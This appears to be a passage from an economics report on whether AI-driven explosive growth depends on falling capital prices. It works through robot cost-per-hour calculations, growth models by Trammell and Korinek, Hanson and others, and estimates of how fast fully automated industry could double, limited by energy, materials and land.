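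In the opening pages of the 2021 article, which Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, Nordhaus calls his conclusion tentative and describes the tests as a source of early warning signs. Others have drawn similarly limited conclusions. According to *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a summary of the debate, Tom Davidson thinks this kind of evidence mostly counts against explosive growth before 2050 and leaves later dates open. The commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?* would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50% based on economic trends alone, but would still give a meaningful probability to one arriving soon.

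The same commenter doubts that information capital would make up almost all capital while physical capital keeps growing slowly, as it does in the model. If AI could run factories that build robots and more factories, physical capital might also grow very fast and remain a large part of the total. The average price of capital would then not have to fall as fast as the price of computers, even during a growth explosion. Nordhaus's price test would stay negative throughout, unless the prices of robots and factories also fell quickly.

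## When a machine becomes cheaper than a worker

A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine does it more cheaply than a worker would:

C / (H × q) < w

C is the yearly cost of the machine, which is its user cost plus running costs such as power and repairs. H is the hours it works in a year, q is its output per hour as a fraction of a worker's, and w is what an hour of the worker's time costs the employer. A machine that costs $60,000 a year, runs for 4,000 hours and works half as fast as a person costs $30 for each hour of human work it replaces.

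Automating a task can become profitable when the machine gets cheaper or more productive, when wages rise, or when interest rates fall. A price index for capital goods captures the drop in the machine's price, and part of the gain in productivity if statisticians adjust well for quality. Automation could therefore become profitable in much of the economy while the measured price of machines hardly changes.

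### What robots cost in 2026

The Japanese manufacturer FANUC sells robots for $17,500 to over $400,000, according to Standard Bots' *FANUC robot prices* (2024), a rival maker's guide with prices for 2026. An entry-level FANUC arm that can work next to people without a safety fence costs about $43,000 from the equipment seller Vention. The arm is only part of the cost, and Standard Bots puts a complete system with a six-axis industrial arm at $150,000 or more. HowToRobot's *Robot price*, a buyer's guide, puts annual running costs at 10–12% of the initial equipment cost.

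For humanoid robots, the most detailed figures come from Agility Robotics, an American company whose robot Digit carries plastic totes in warehouses and factories. Agility is about to go public and had to file its business plan with the regulator. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that the next Digit will cost about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, and should last five years. Agility compares the robot with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, including benefits.

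The table shows the cost per hour of each robot. The initial cost is spread over five years in equal payments that include interest, and running costs are added. One shift is 2,000 hours a year. The 22% interest rate comes from the earlier example with 20% growth. The calculations are this report's own and assume that each robot does as much in an hour as a worker.

| Robot | Initial cost | Running cost per year | One shift, 5% interest | Two shifts, 5% interest | One shift, 22% interest | Two shifts, 22% interest |
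|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm, complete system | $150,000 | $16,500 | $26 | $13 | $34 | $17 |
| Digit | $220,000 | $36,000 | $43 | $22 | $56 | $28 |

At 5% interest, the arm is cheaper than the worker at $30.50 an hour even on one shift, while Digit has to run two shifts to be cheaper. At 22%, the arm on one shift becomes more expensive than the worker, and Digit's advantage on two shifts shrinks from about $9 an hour to $2. High interest rates during a growth explosion would therefore hold back automation wherever it was only just profitable, unless wages rose as well.

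Working hours affect a robot's hourly cost so much that published estimates differ more than tenfold. Chaddha and Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, a commentary co-written by an investor, cite $2 an hour from the consultancy Roland Berger, $10–12 from JPMorgan and more than $35 from reports on early deployments. The $2 figure covers running costs but not the purchase or lease. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, reports that a leased Digit robot costs about $51 an hour on a 40-hour week, but only $17 on two ten-hour shifts six days a week. It has to work about 68 hours a week to cost less per hour than the worker Agility uses for comparison.

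Agility's own plan assumes that each robot works 120 hours a week, or about 31,000 hours over its life, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) in *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定*. The next Digit should manage this if it meets the company's target of more than 20 working hours a day (Ticong 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). But the hours are still a projection. All the Digits at customer sites have together worked about 65,000 hours, roughly the planned lifetime total for two robots.

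### Four ways to close the gap

Agility has not published how many totes Digit moves in an hour, so nobody outside the company and its customers can check whether it keeps up with a person. Chaddha and Minevich cite a JPMorgan estimate that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. If that applies to Digit, robots running two shifts do an hour's worth of human work for $43. The table shows how far each part of the condition would have to change, on its own, for the robot to cost the same as the worker (own calculations).

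| Change | Today | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper robot | $220,000 initial cost | $108,000 |
| More capable robot | 50% of a worker's output per hour | 71% |
| Higher wages | $30.50 an hour | $43.40 |
| Lower interest | 5% | Not enough: $40 an hour even at 0% |

If wages rose 2% a year faster than prices, the gap would close in about 18 years. Better software could close it sooner. Huxiu describes a robot from the Chinese company Robotera (星动纪元) that handled about 100 items an hour when it started at a logistics centre. After half a year of tuning and improvements to its AI model, it handled 1,200 an hour, about as many as a skilled worker.

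Robotera has not published the price of this project. If the robot costs $22 an hour, like Digit on two shifts, the cost per item falls from 22 cents to 1.8 cents. A worker who costs $30.50 an hour and handles 1,200 items costs 2.5 cents per item (own calculation). The robot therefore goes from almost nine times as expensive as the worker to nearly 30% cheaper, with no change in the price of the hardware. The calculation leaves out the engineers' time, which Huxiu notes is missing from the public figures. But a company that has paid for the improvement can copy much of it to its other robots.

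Some humanoid robot bodies already sell for less than $30,000. *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* (Gonzales, 2026) lists the Chinese manufacturer Unitree's G1 at $13,500 and its larger H2 at $29,900, and the American company 1X's home robot NEO at $20,000. ENGINEAI, another Chinese manufacturer, says that a humanoid capable of practical work now costs less than 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000 (TechNode, *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000*, 2026).

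If a G1 lasted five years and cost as much to run, relative to its price, as an industrial arm, it would cost about $2.30 an hour on one shift. It would break even at a thirteenth of a person's speed (own calculation). Yet the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that people have not seen Unitree's humanoids as useful beyond entertainment and research. NEO may need a remote human supervisor for tasks it has not learned, which adds a wage to its cost. Halving the price of robots like these again would change little, because the main obstacle is what they can do.

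Fast price declines can even discourage buyers. SemiAnalysis reports that Unitree cut its prices from over $50,000 to $27,300 within 12 to 18 months. A buyer who paid the old price lost nearly half the robot's value in that time, not counting wear.

### Automation at a constant robot price

The best argument that falling prices are not a precondition for a growth explosion relies on wages alone. Trammell and Korinek set it out in the 2025 revision of their review. Capital in their model takes two forms. Equipment, such as an oven or a lathe, needs someone to operate it. Robots can do everything that workers do, including operating the equipment. Output is

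Y = A × (zK)^α × (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

where K is all capital, z is the share of it that is equipment, L is the number of workers and A is productivity. Each unit of capital in the form of robots does the work of θ people, so a robot that replaces one person costs 1/θ units of output. This price never changes.

At first robots aren't worth building, and all capital is equipment. One more unit of equipment adds αY/K to yearly output. One more worker adds (1 − α)Y/L, which is also the wage, and a unit of robots would add θ times as much as a worker. Firms start to build robots when these add more than equipment does:

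θ(1 − α)Y/L > αY/K

Rearranging gives

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

Another way to state the automation condition is that a robot must cost less to use than a worker. The cost of using a robot is the return the firm could have earned by buying equipment instead. As the economy grows, wages rise while the return on equipment stays the same, so the worker eventually becomes more expensive than the robot.

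Suppose α is 40% and a robot that can do everything a worker does costs $1 million. Firms begin to build robots when capital per worker passes $1 million × 0.4/0.6, or about $667,000. The table shows how long this takes if capital per worker starts at $200,000 and grows by 2% a year (own calculations).

| Price of a robot that replaces one worker | Capital per worker at the threshold | Years until then, constant robot price | Years until then, robot price falls 5% a year |
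|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $333,000 | 26 | 7 |
| $1 million | $667,000 | 61 | 17 |
| $10 million | $6.7 million | 177 | 49 |

Even a $10 million robot whose price never fell would eventually be worth building, but only after 177 years. Each halving of the price brings the date forward by 35 years. In this model, full automation does not require cheap robots, but the price of robots largely determines whether it happens this century.

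Past the threshold, a shortage of workers no longer limits what extra capital can produce, because firms can build more robots along with more equipment. Output becomes proportional to K + L/θ. In the example, a worker then adds as much to output as $1 million of capital. People can accumulate capital without limit while the number of workers stays fixed, so capital's share of income rises towards 100%, and growth accelerates.

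Growth accelerates slowly at first because capital's share is still only 40% at the threshold, when firms build the first robots. Suppose growth is 2% a year at that point, people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. If the price of robots stays constant, growth is only 3% fifty years later. If the price falls by 5% a year from the threshold on, growth reaches 23% over the same period (own calculation from Trammell and Korinek's equation). The change of regime does not require robot prices to fall, but a growth explosion within a lifetime of it probably would, unless people saved much more or general productivity rose much faster.

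The argument rests on two assumptions. One is that machines able to do all human work can be built at *some* price. Trammell and Korinek consider this feasible in principle, but nobody sells such a machine today. Digit carries totes, and even a buyer with $10 million can't get a version that also repairs the conveyor and trains new staff. Until someone knows how to build an all-purpose robot, θ is in effect zero, and no rise in wages is enough to make the machine cheaper than a worker. If such a robot became available for $10 million, that would be an enormous price decline in efficiency units, although no price index would show it.

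The other assumption is that wages keep rising relative to the price of robots. They do in the model, because general productivity grows steadily and robots are made from the same output as everything else. If building a robot still took as many hours of skilled work in fifty years as it does today, its price would rise with wages and workers would never become more expensive than robots. Past prices support the model's assumption. General industrial machinery cost about the same relative to output in 2020 as in 1970, while wages rose considerably.

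Wages need to rise only until they reach the threshold. After that, accumulating capital no longer raises them, because an employer can always buy a robot instead of hiring a worker. Wages then rise only if general productivity grows faster than α times the rate at which robots improve. With α at 40% and robots improving by 10% a year, wages would fall if general productivity grew by less than 4% a year.

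### Hanson's earlier version

The idea that high wages encourage firms to mechanise goes back at least to the economic historian Habakkuk in 1962. Trammell and Korinek credit Robin Hanson, among others, with seeing that the idea also applies to machines that can do everything. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson modelled an economy with workers, ordinary computers, other capital, and computers intelligent enough to replace a person. Investors build intelligent machines once the wage reaches the machines' user cost, which excludes wear in this model. Until then wages rise with output per person, and afterwards they fall with the price of computers.

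Hanson illustrated the model with computer prices that halve every two years. In this example, the world economy grows by 4.3% a year before the transition and by 45% a year after it. He considered his assumptions conservative, partly because general technology improves at the same slow rate throughout and doubling all inputs less than doubles output.

But in this example, the gap between wages and computer costs narrows mainly because computers get cheaper. Before the transition, wages rise by 2.8% a year while the cost of computers falls by about 30%, so falling computer prices account for more than nine-tenths of the narrowing. They also cause nearly all of the acceleration in growth. With constant computer prices, growth under Hanson's formula is 2.9% before the transition and 4.3% after it (own calculations). Trammell and Korinek use Hanson's condition, but the growth explosion in his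 own example depends on falling computer prices.

A second version of the model has many types of job, and people have a larger advantage over computers in some than in others. Computers do the jobs where they cost less than a person for the same work, so they take over more jobs as they get cheaper. Hanson calculates that computers could go from doing 25% of all jobs to 75% in four years if people's advantage in the harder jobs were three times their advantage in the easier ones. This again assumes that computer prices halve every two years, and that output per person grows by 22% a year, so the takeover is fast partly because growth is already explosive.

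### When machines learn from the work itself

People may keep doing a task that machines can do if there are too few machines. Trammell and Korinek show this with a model in which all tasks matter equally and a machine does as much as a person in any task that machines can do. People stop doing these automatable tasks only when there is at least as much capital per automatable task as labour per remaining task. This takes one machine per worker if machines can do half of all tasks, nine if they can do 90%, and 99 if they can do 99% (own calculation). If AI suddenly became able to do almost everything, people would keep working in many automatable tasks until the economy had built enough machines, which would take longer if machines were expensive.

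Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, explain how capability and the amount of capital could grow together. In their model, either workers or capital can do any task. How much a unit of capital gets done in a given task is

f × D^η

where D is the data that the economy has collected by doing the task, f measures how useful such data is, and η is between zero and one, so each extra piece of data helps less than the one before. If η is 0.3, for example, ten times as much data doubles the productivity of capital.

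Firms automate a task when capital's productivity in it, relative to a worker's, is higher than the rent of capital relative to the wage. Data can therefore expand the set of automated tasks by making capital more productive, and saving can expand it by making capital more plentiful, which lowers its rent relative to the wage.

With a fixed amount of capital, automation may start quickly but becomes very slow. Each halving of the share of tasks that people do takes longer than the one before. Capital can do the remaining tasks, but not well enough to justify its rent. Farboodi and colleagues suggest this case resembles the near future, when supply chains limit how fast companies can add computing power.

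When people can also save and build more capital, the two processes reinforce each other. More output generates more data, and the data makes capital more productive, so there is more output to invest. Either process alone produces only limited growth, but together they produce a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

This happens even if tasks are complements. In Nordhaus's model, growth explodes only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. Farboodi and colleagues agree that capital and labour can be complements while the boundary between their tasks is fixed. But the boundary keeps moving, and within each task a machine can completely replace a worker. An economist who measured the elasticity over a few years when the boundary barely moved could find a low value and wrongly conclude that an explosion was impossible. Low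 estimates of the elasticity are therefore weaker evidence against explosive growth than they appear.

As in Nordhaus's model, only the price of capital per efficiency unit falls, here because data accumulates. Wages eventually stagnate because losing tasks to better machines cancels out the gain from working alongside them. So capital takes over the last tasks only because it keeps improving, whereas in Trammell and Korinek's model rising wages also contribute.

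The explosion depends on the assumption that more data keeps making capital more productive in every task, without limit, and that data never goes out of date. Farboodi and colleagues base their formula on language models, whose errors decline predictably as training data grows, and they acknowledge that equating lower error with higher economic productivity is a substantial assumption. That assumption is easier to accept for software than for physical work. Robotera's robot became twelve times faster by learning to use its arms better. To become twelve times faster again, it would have to handle four items a second, which would probably require different arms.

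## When machines make machines

The balanced-growth formula does not apply once machines do all the work, including building more machines. Growth then depends on the *level* of capital prices, because the stock of machines grows at

g = s × A/p − d

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, A is a machine's yearly output, p is its price in units of output, and d is the fraction of machines that wear out each year. Take a machine that costs $100,000 and produces $50,000 of output a year. If owners reinvest half of that output, every four machines pay for one new machine a year, which adds 25% to the stock. If 5% of machines wear out, the stock grows by 20%. Output grows at the same rate, because every machine produces the same amount.

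In rich countries, capital is worth roughly three years of output, so A/p is about one third. Suppose machines took over every job, this ratio stayed the same, and people reinvested 25% of output while 5% of capital wore out each year. The economy would grow by only 3.3% a year. If a machine produced output worth its price in one year, growth would be 20%. The table gives growth rates for other combinations of A/p and the reinvestment rate, all with 5% depreciation (own calculations).

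| Years for a machine to produce its own price (p/A) | 25% reinvested | 50% reinvested | 75% reinvested | 100% reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.8% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 12% | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 70% | 95% |

Full automation is therefore not enough for a growth explosion. Machines also have to be cheap relative to what they produce, or people have to reinvest much more than they do now. If people reinvest 25%, growth reaches Nordhaus's threshold of 20% only if machines pay for themselves within a year. If they reinvest 75%, machines can take three years to pay for themselves, about as long as capital takes today.

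If p stays constant, so does the growth rate, but if p falls, growth accelerates. If p starts at three years' output and 25% of output is reinvested, growth would rise from 3.3% to 20% in about 21 years, and to 30% in 28, with p falling 5% a year. If p fell 1% a year, growth would take about 110 years to reach 20% (own calculations).

Output per machine matters as much as price. A factory that runs three shifts instead of one gets up to three times as much output from the same equipment. This affects growth as much as a two-thirds cut in the equipment's price, but a price index for capital goods would not show the gain.

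### How much people would reinvest

People would probably reinvest a larger share of output, because full automation would make investment very profitable. A machine that produces output worth a third of its price each year and loses 5% to wear returns about 28% a year. In the standard condition from earlier, r = ρ + σg, people respond to high returns by postponing consumption. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a study by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, cites estimates of σ between about 1 and 2. With ρ at 2%, people reinvest 94% of output and the economy grows by 26% a year if σ is 1; if σ is 2, they reinvest 55% and it grows by 13% (own calculations). On these assumptions, full automation would cause very fast growth even if capital never became cheaper than it is today.

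People may not behave like this. They now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). A condition that fits ordinary interest rates may fail at a rate of 28%. Trammell and Korinek note that higher interest rates can raise or lower saving. Automation would shift income from workers to owners of capital, who save more on average. But if most capital belongs to retired people who want to spend their wealth, saving could fall.

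Competition between countries might raise saving rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an example of two equally large countries that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, doubling in about ten months, if they reinvested everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) worry that authoritarian governments could outgrow democracies by forcing their citizens to save more.

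### Why automation would make machines cheaper

Labour makes up a large share of the cost of capital goods. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that it accounts for very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar share for British industry and construction, and Goolsbee and Syverson's figure for American construction was 42% of revenue.

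These figures understate labour's role because they leave out the labour used to make the materials and parts a manufacturer buys. A commenter on *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* argues that skilled labour is often the largest cost of complex equipment once the whole supply chain is included. Suppose a $100,000 machine contains $50,000 of wages, $30,000 of parts, $10,000 of profit and interest, and $10,000 of payments for land, ore and energy. If every supplier along the chain has the same mix of costs, wages make up about $71,000 of the total (own calculation with invented numbers). Making labour free in the final factory alone would halve the machine's price, while making it free along the whole chain would cut the price by about 71%.

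If robots can build robots, their own cost also falls, though not to zero. Suppose that supplying one year of robot work takes $10,000 of machine rental and 0.6 years of work, and that a worker earns $50,000 a year. With human labour, a year of robot work costs $10,000 + 0.6 × $50,000, or $40,000. That is less than the wage, so the manufacturer replaces its own workers with robots, and the cost falls to $10,000 + 0.6 × $40,000, or $34,000. Repeating the substitution lowers the cost towards $25,000.

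At that point, wages no longer affect the cost of robots. If wages double to $100,000 while machine rental stays the same, a year of robot work still costs $25,000. But if supplying a year of robot work took 1.2 years of work, making robots would use more work than the robots supplied, so they could not replace the people who make them.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, build a growth model around a general version of this self-replication condition. In the model, people accumulate capital faster than labour, so wages rise relative to the rental price of machines. Self-replication ties the price of robots to that rental price, so robots get steadily cheaper relative to workers and firms automate more. If people are patient enough to keep saving, growth continues without any technical progress, even when capital is hard to substitute for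 labour within individual industries. Like Trammell and Korinek, though, Ray and Mookherjee assume that robots can already do every task at some price, which is not yet true.

Automation that reduced all costs equally would make machines cheaper relative to wages but not relative to consumer goods and services. Growth would still accelerate, because owners could reinvest the part of output that now goes to workers. Capital goods would become cheaper relative to consumer goods and services only if automation went further in producing capital goods. That seems plausible, since much of what people consume is services such as childcare, which they may prefer a human to provide.

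### Automating only the production of capital goods

Trammell and Korinek examine an extreme case of this, following Mookherjee and Ray. Machines build machines without human help, but consumer goods and services still need workers. If K is the number of machines and a share s of them builds new machines, the stock grows by

sAK − dK

per year, where A is now the number of machines that one machine builds in a year. The other machines work alongside L people to produce consumption:

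C = ((1 − s)K)^α × L^(1−α)

With A at 1, s at 25% and d at 5%, the number of machines grows by 20% a year. If α is 40%, consumption grows by only about 7.6% a year, because the number of workers stays the same. After ten years there are 6.2 times as many machines but only 2.1 times as much consumption (own calculations).

The price of a machine relative to consumption falls by about 10% a year in this example, or by two-thirds over the decade (own calculation). The machines do not improve, and each still builds one new machine a year. They become cheaper because their number grows faster than the amount of consumption that people can exchange for them. Self-replication causes the rapid fall in capital prices here, and the fall would appear only after machines had taken over the production of machines.

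The constant 40% share matters a lot. If machines and workers were gross complements in producing consumption, extra machines would soon add very little, and consumption would grow only as fast as technology that makes workers more productive. An economy could then have explosive growth in steel, robots and factories while living standards rose slowly. If they were gross substitutes, consumption would eventually take off as well. Trammell and Korinek set the intermediate case aside because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. They also report that the supply chains for robots and computers show little evidence so far of a growth explosion led by capital goods.

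### How fast an industrial base could double

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast fully automated industry could grow with today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to direct it. They begin with American factories, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value added with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, the factories would need about two years to produce capital worth as much as their own. They assume that AI management would shorten this by a factor of two to four, and estimate that it would take a year or less.

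The two-year figure assumes that factories reinvest everything. If owners reinvested a quarter and 5% of the capital wore out each year, the same factories would grow by 7% a year and take about ten years to double (own calculation). The calculation also treats the wages in value added as available for reinvestment, although a robot workforce would cost something. Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to offset that cost.

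As a check, they calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. They assume that a $100,000 robot works three times as many hours as a person and produces twice as much per hour, so it replaces six workers on $40,000 a year and earns back its price in five months. After accounting for the cost of new factories, the difficulty of building them quickly, and savings from cheap AI labour, they again arrive at about a year. In a similar calculation, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a robot that replaces five workers on $50,000 a year and costs $25,000 a year to run, and find that it pays for itself in under six months.

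Robot payback times are weak evidence about self-replication. They are calculated by valuing a robot's work at today's wages, which reflect a shortage of workers that robots would end. Doubling the number of robots would not double output without more machine tools, buildings and electricity. No current robot comes close to the assumed performance. At half a worker's speed and Agility's planned 120 hours a week, Digit would take about 3.7 years to earn back its $220,000 price (own calculation). Davidson and Hadshar themselves put less weight on this method.

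MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider automated factories that can build an equal number of new factories in two years. If 75% of them do so while the rest produce other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. The two-year figure is an assumption, loosely based on the one to three years it takes to build a power station or a high-tech factory.

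The most detailed estimate comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder uses official tables that record what each of 398 American industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment and buildings that each industry uses. He then looks for the fastest growth rate at which every industry could get all the inputs it needs. For each good i, output x_i has to cover three uses:

x_i = Σ_j (a_ij + d_ij + g × b_ij) × x_j

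The sum runs over all industries j. For each dollar of industry j's output, a_ij is the amount of good i that the industry uses up, d_ij is the amount that replaces its worn-out capital, and b_ij is the amount in its capital stock. The highest possible g is the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician who first analysed such economies. With only one good, the equation reduces to the self-replication formula when everything is reinvested.

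The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds costs and delays. The last column gives the doubling time if factories run around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| Assumptions, each added to the previous ones | Doubling time, current operation | Doubling time, around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
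| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Equipment takes 1 month and structures 6 months to become useful | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

This is much faster than the 28% a year in the simple calculation with three years' worth of capital and full reinvestment, mainly because Binder's economy includes only the industries needed to make capital goods. It builds no houses, which make up almost half of the American capital stock but do not help produce machines. The same method gives similar results for other rich countries, from about one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany.

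The price of robots has little effect on growth in this model. The central case assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and does the work of four people. If robots and computing power cost ten times as much, the doubling time with factories running around the clock rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Robot manufacturing and data centres together make up only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy, compared with 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. The prices of ordinary factories, machine tools and power plants matter most. By these estimates, such capital is already cheap enough for very fast growth, but machines cannot yet build and run it without people.

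That ability is an assumption of the model, and data on current production can't test it. A forum post about Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026) objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder replies to one version of the doubt, that some tasks will always need people. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other tasks could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This works only if the displaced workers can do the remaining tasks. A shortage of technicians who can repair chip-making equipment, for example, would appear much sooner.

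Growth could also accelerate as robot makers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from learning curves in other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. Any number of doublings would then take less than six years in total (own calculation). Physical limits would keep growth from accelerating indefinitely. Davidson and Hadshar cite fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, whose populations take about six weeks, to suggest an upper limit on speed. But animals eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas an industrial economy has to mine, refine and assemble everything it uses.

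### Construction time, energy and materials

A half-finished factory ties up capital without producing anything, and the faster the economy would otherwise grow, the more construction delays reduce growth. Suppose machines earn back their price in a year and depreciate by 5% a year. If people reinvest a quarter of output, a one-year delay between buying a machine and using it reduces growth from 20% to about 16% a year. If they reinvest everything, the same delay reduces growth from 95% to about 54% (own calculations).

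In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a two-year delay for structures lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 17, before equipment delays are counted. The relevant delay is about half the construction time, since builders buy materials gradually. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder expects robot crews to need three to six months. Permits could still cause delays, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the delays would become so costly that some country would waive the permits and soon have most of the world's industry.

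Binder's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, published by Forethought, discusses why a fast-growing economy would favour cheap, disposable infrastructure. Suppose a solid factory building costs $10 million and loses 3% of its value a year, while a flimsy one costs $6 million and loses 20%. At an interest rate of 5%, the user cost formula gives a yearly cost of $0.8 million for the solid building and $1.5 million for the flimsy one. At 50%, the flimsy building is cheaper to use, at $4.2 million a year compared with $5.3 million (own calculation). Some capital could therefore become cheaper to buy simply because firms stopped paying for durability.

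Energy is a more serious constraint. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that ran entirely on electricity from solar panels and batteries, at the costs expected for 2030, would double in about 1.5 years instead of 0.9. With nuclear power, doubling would take 1.4 years.

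MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could increase the world's energy use 100-fold. But if energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in less than seven years (own calculation). The panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times as much as all known and estimated resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest extracting copper from ordinary rock, which contains about 0.006%. That looks unpromising, because below about 0.1% the metal is locked inside other minerals, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites estimates that extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Replacing copper with aluminium is more realistic, because aluminium is abundant and a cable with about 60% more cross-sectional area carries the same current.

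Other metals would slow growth only slightly, because mining makes up a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Together these increases would lengthen the doubling time by about a week or two. The effect would be much larger if oil and gas also became harder to extract. If all mining and drilling needed ten times as much capital per unit of output, the economy would take 2.2 years to double.

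### Land and other fixed factors

Land differs from copper or oil because people can hardly produce more of it at any price. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor to their model:

Y = A × F(K, L)^a × W^(1−a)

Here W is the fixed amount of land, 1 − a is its share of income, and A is total factor productivity. F combines capital and labour, and grows roughly in proportion to capital once machines can replace workers. As machines multiply, each has less land to work with and so produces less.

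How much this slows growth depends on the share of income that goes to land. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that all natural resources together receive under 5% of income. The table shows how fast the capital stock grows when machines initially earn back their price in a year, with 25% reinvestment, 5% depreciation and no technical progress (own calculations).

| Size of capital stock | Growth, land share 5% | Growth, land share 20% |
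|---|---|---|
| Initial level | 20% | 20% |
| 10 times larger | 17% | 11% |
| 1,000 times larger | 13% | 1% |
| 1 million times larger | 8% | Growth has stopped |

If land's share is 5%, land hardly matters until the economy is enormous. After that, technical progress can sustain growth at a rate equal to productivity growth divided by land's share. If productivity grows by 1% a year, the economy can grow by 20% a year with a land share of 5%, but by only 5% a year with a share of 20%.

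The fixed share is a favourable assumption. If land or some other resource is a gross complement to machines, its share of income rises as machines multiply, until the resource limits output completely. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely to happen soon, since resources' share of income is small and has not risen much. But that record comes from a world economy that grew by a few per cent a year and had decades to find substitutes for scarce materials.

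### The first few years

Even with full automation, today's economy could not immediately grow at these rates, because it makes too few of the goods that produce other goods. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output, compared with 17% in the fastest-growing economy described in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and primary metals make up 0.6%, compared with 7%. The United States would first have to use its existing machine tools to make more machine tools.

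Physical goods could become more expensive at first. Binder expects investors to outbid each other for machinery and construction workers as soon as AI can do human work, which would raise prices and make it profitable to run idle factories. Automation would lower the cost of building machines, but buyers would benefit only once production had caught up with demand. In his simulations, annual robot output rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Electricity generation grows more slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital. It takes about four years to double, and another two to double again.

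## Whether slow-improving capital would hold growth back

The fastest scenarios for self-replicating machines need robots that can do every kind of work, including building factories. But a growth explosion might not need such robots if computing became cheap and plentiful enough to transform the economy by itself, even while factories, vehicles and power stations cost about what they do now. Skeptical economists point to weak links, which are essential tasks, the scarcest of which limit total output. The idea comes from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer. It was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings leaked in the cold, however well its other parts worked.

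Suppose an economy has two inputs, computing (C) and everything else (P), and each earns half of income at first. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

One unit of each input gives one unit of output. The table shows what happens when only computing increases (own calculations). The last column is what a firm would pay to rent one more unit of computing.

| Computing | Output | Computing's share of income | Rental price of computing relative to output |
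|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 0.1% | 0.000004 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% | 0 |

A thousandfold increase in computing almost doubles output and lowers the price of computing by a factor of 250,000. Adding still more computing can't push output past double its original level; that requires more of everything else. In an economy like this, an extremely low price for computing mainly means that computing is no longer scarce.

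The past half-century looks somewhat like this. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also shows that the share of business income paid to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms use far more computing than in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as expected with an elasticity below one.

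An earlier calculation showed that computers could add ten percentage points to growth, without any contribution from other capital, if they earned about 23% of national income. Falling prices alone would not raise their share that high, because the share they earn from tasks they already do tends to shrink as they get cheaper, so they would also have to take over many new tasks.

### What unlimited AI could add

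Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines could suddenly do some tasks in unlimited amounts. If those tasks earn a share s of income and the elasticity between tasks is σ, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

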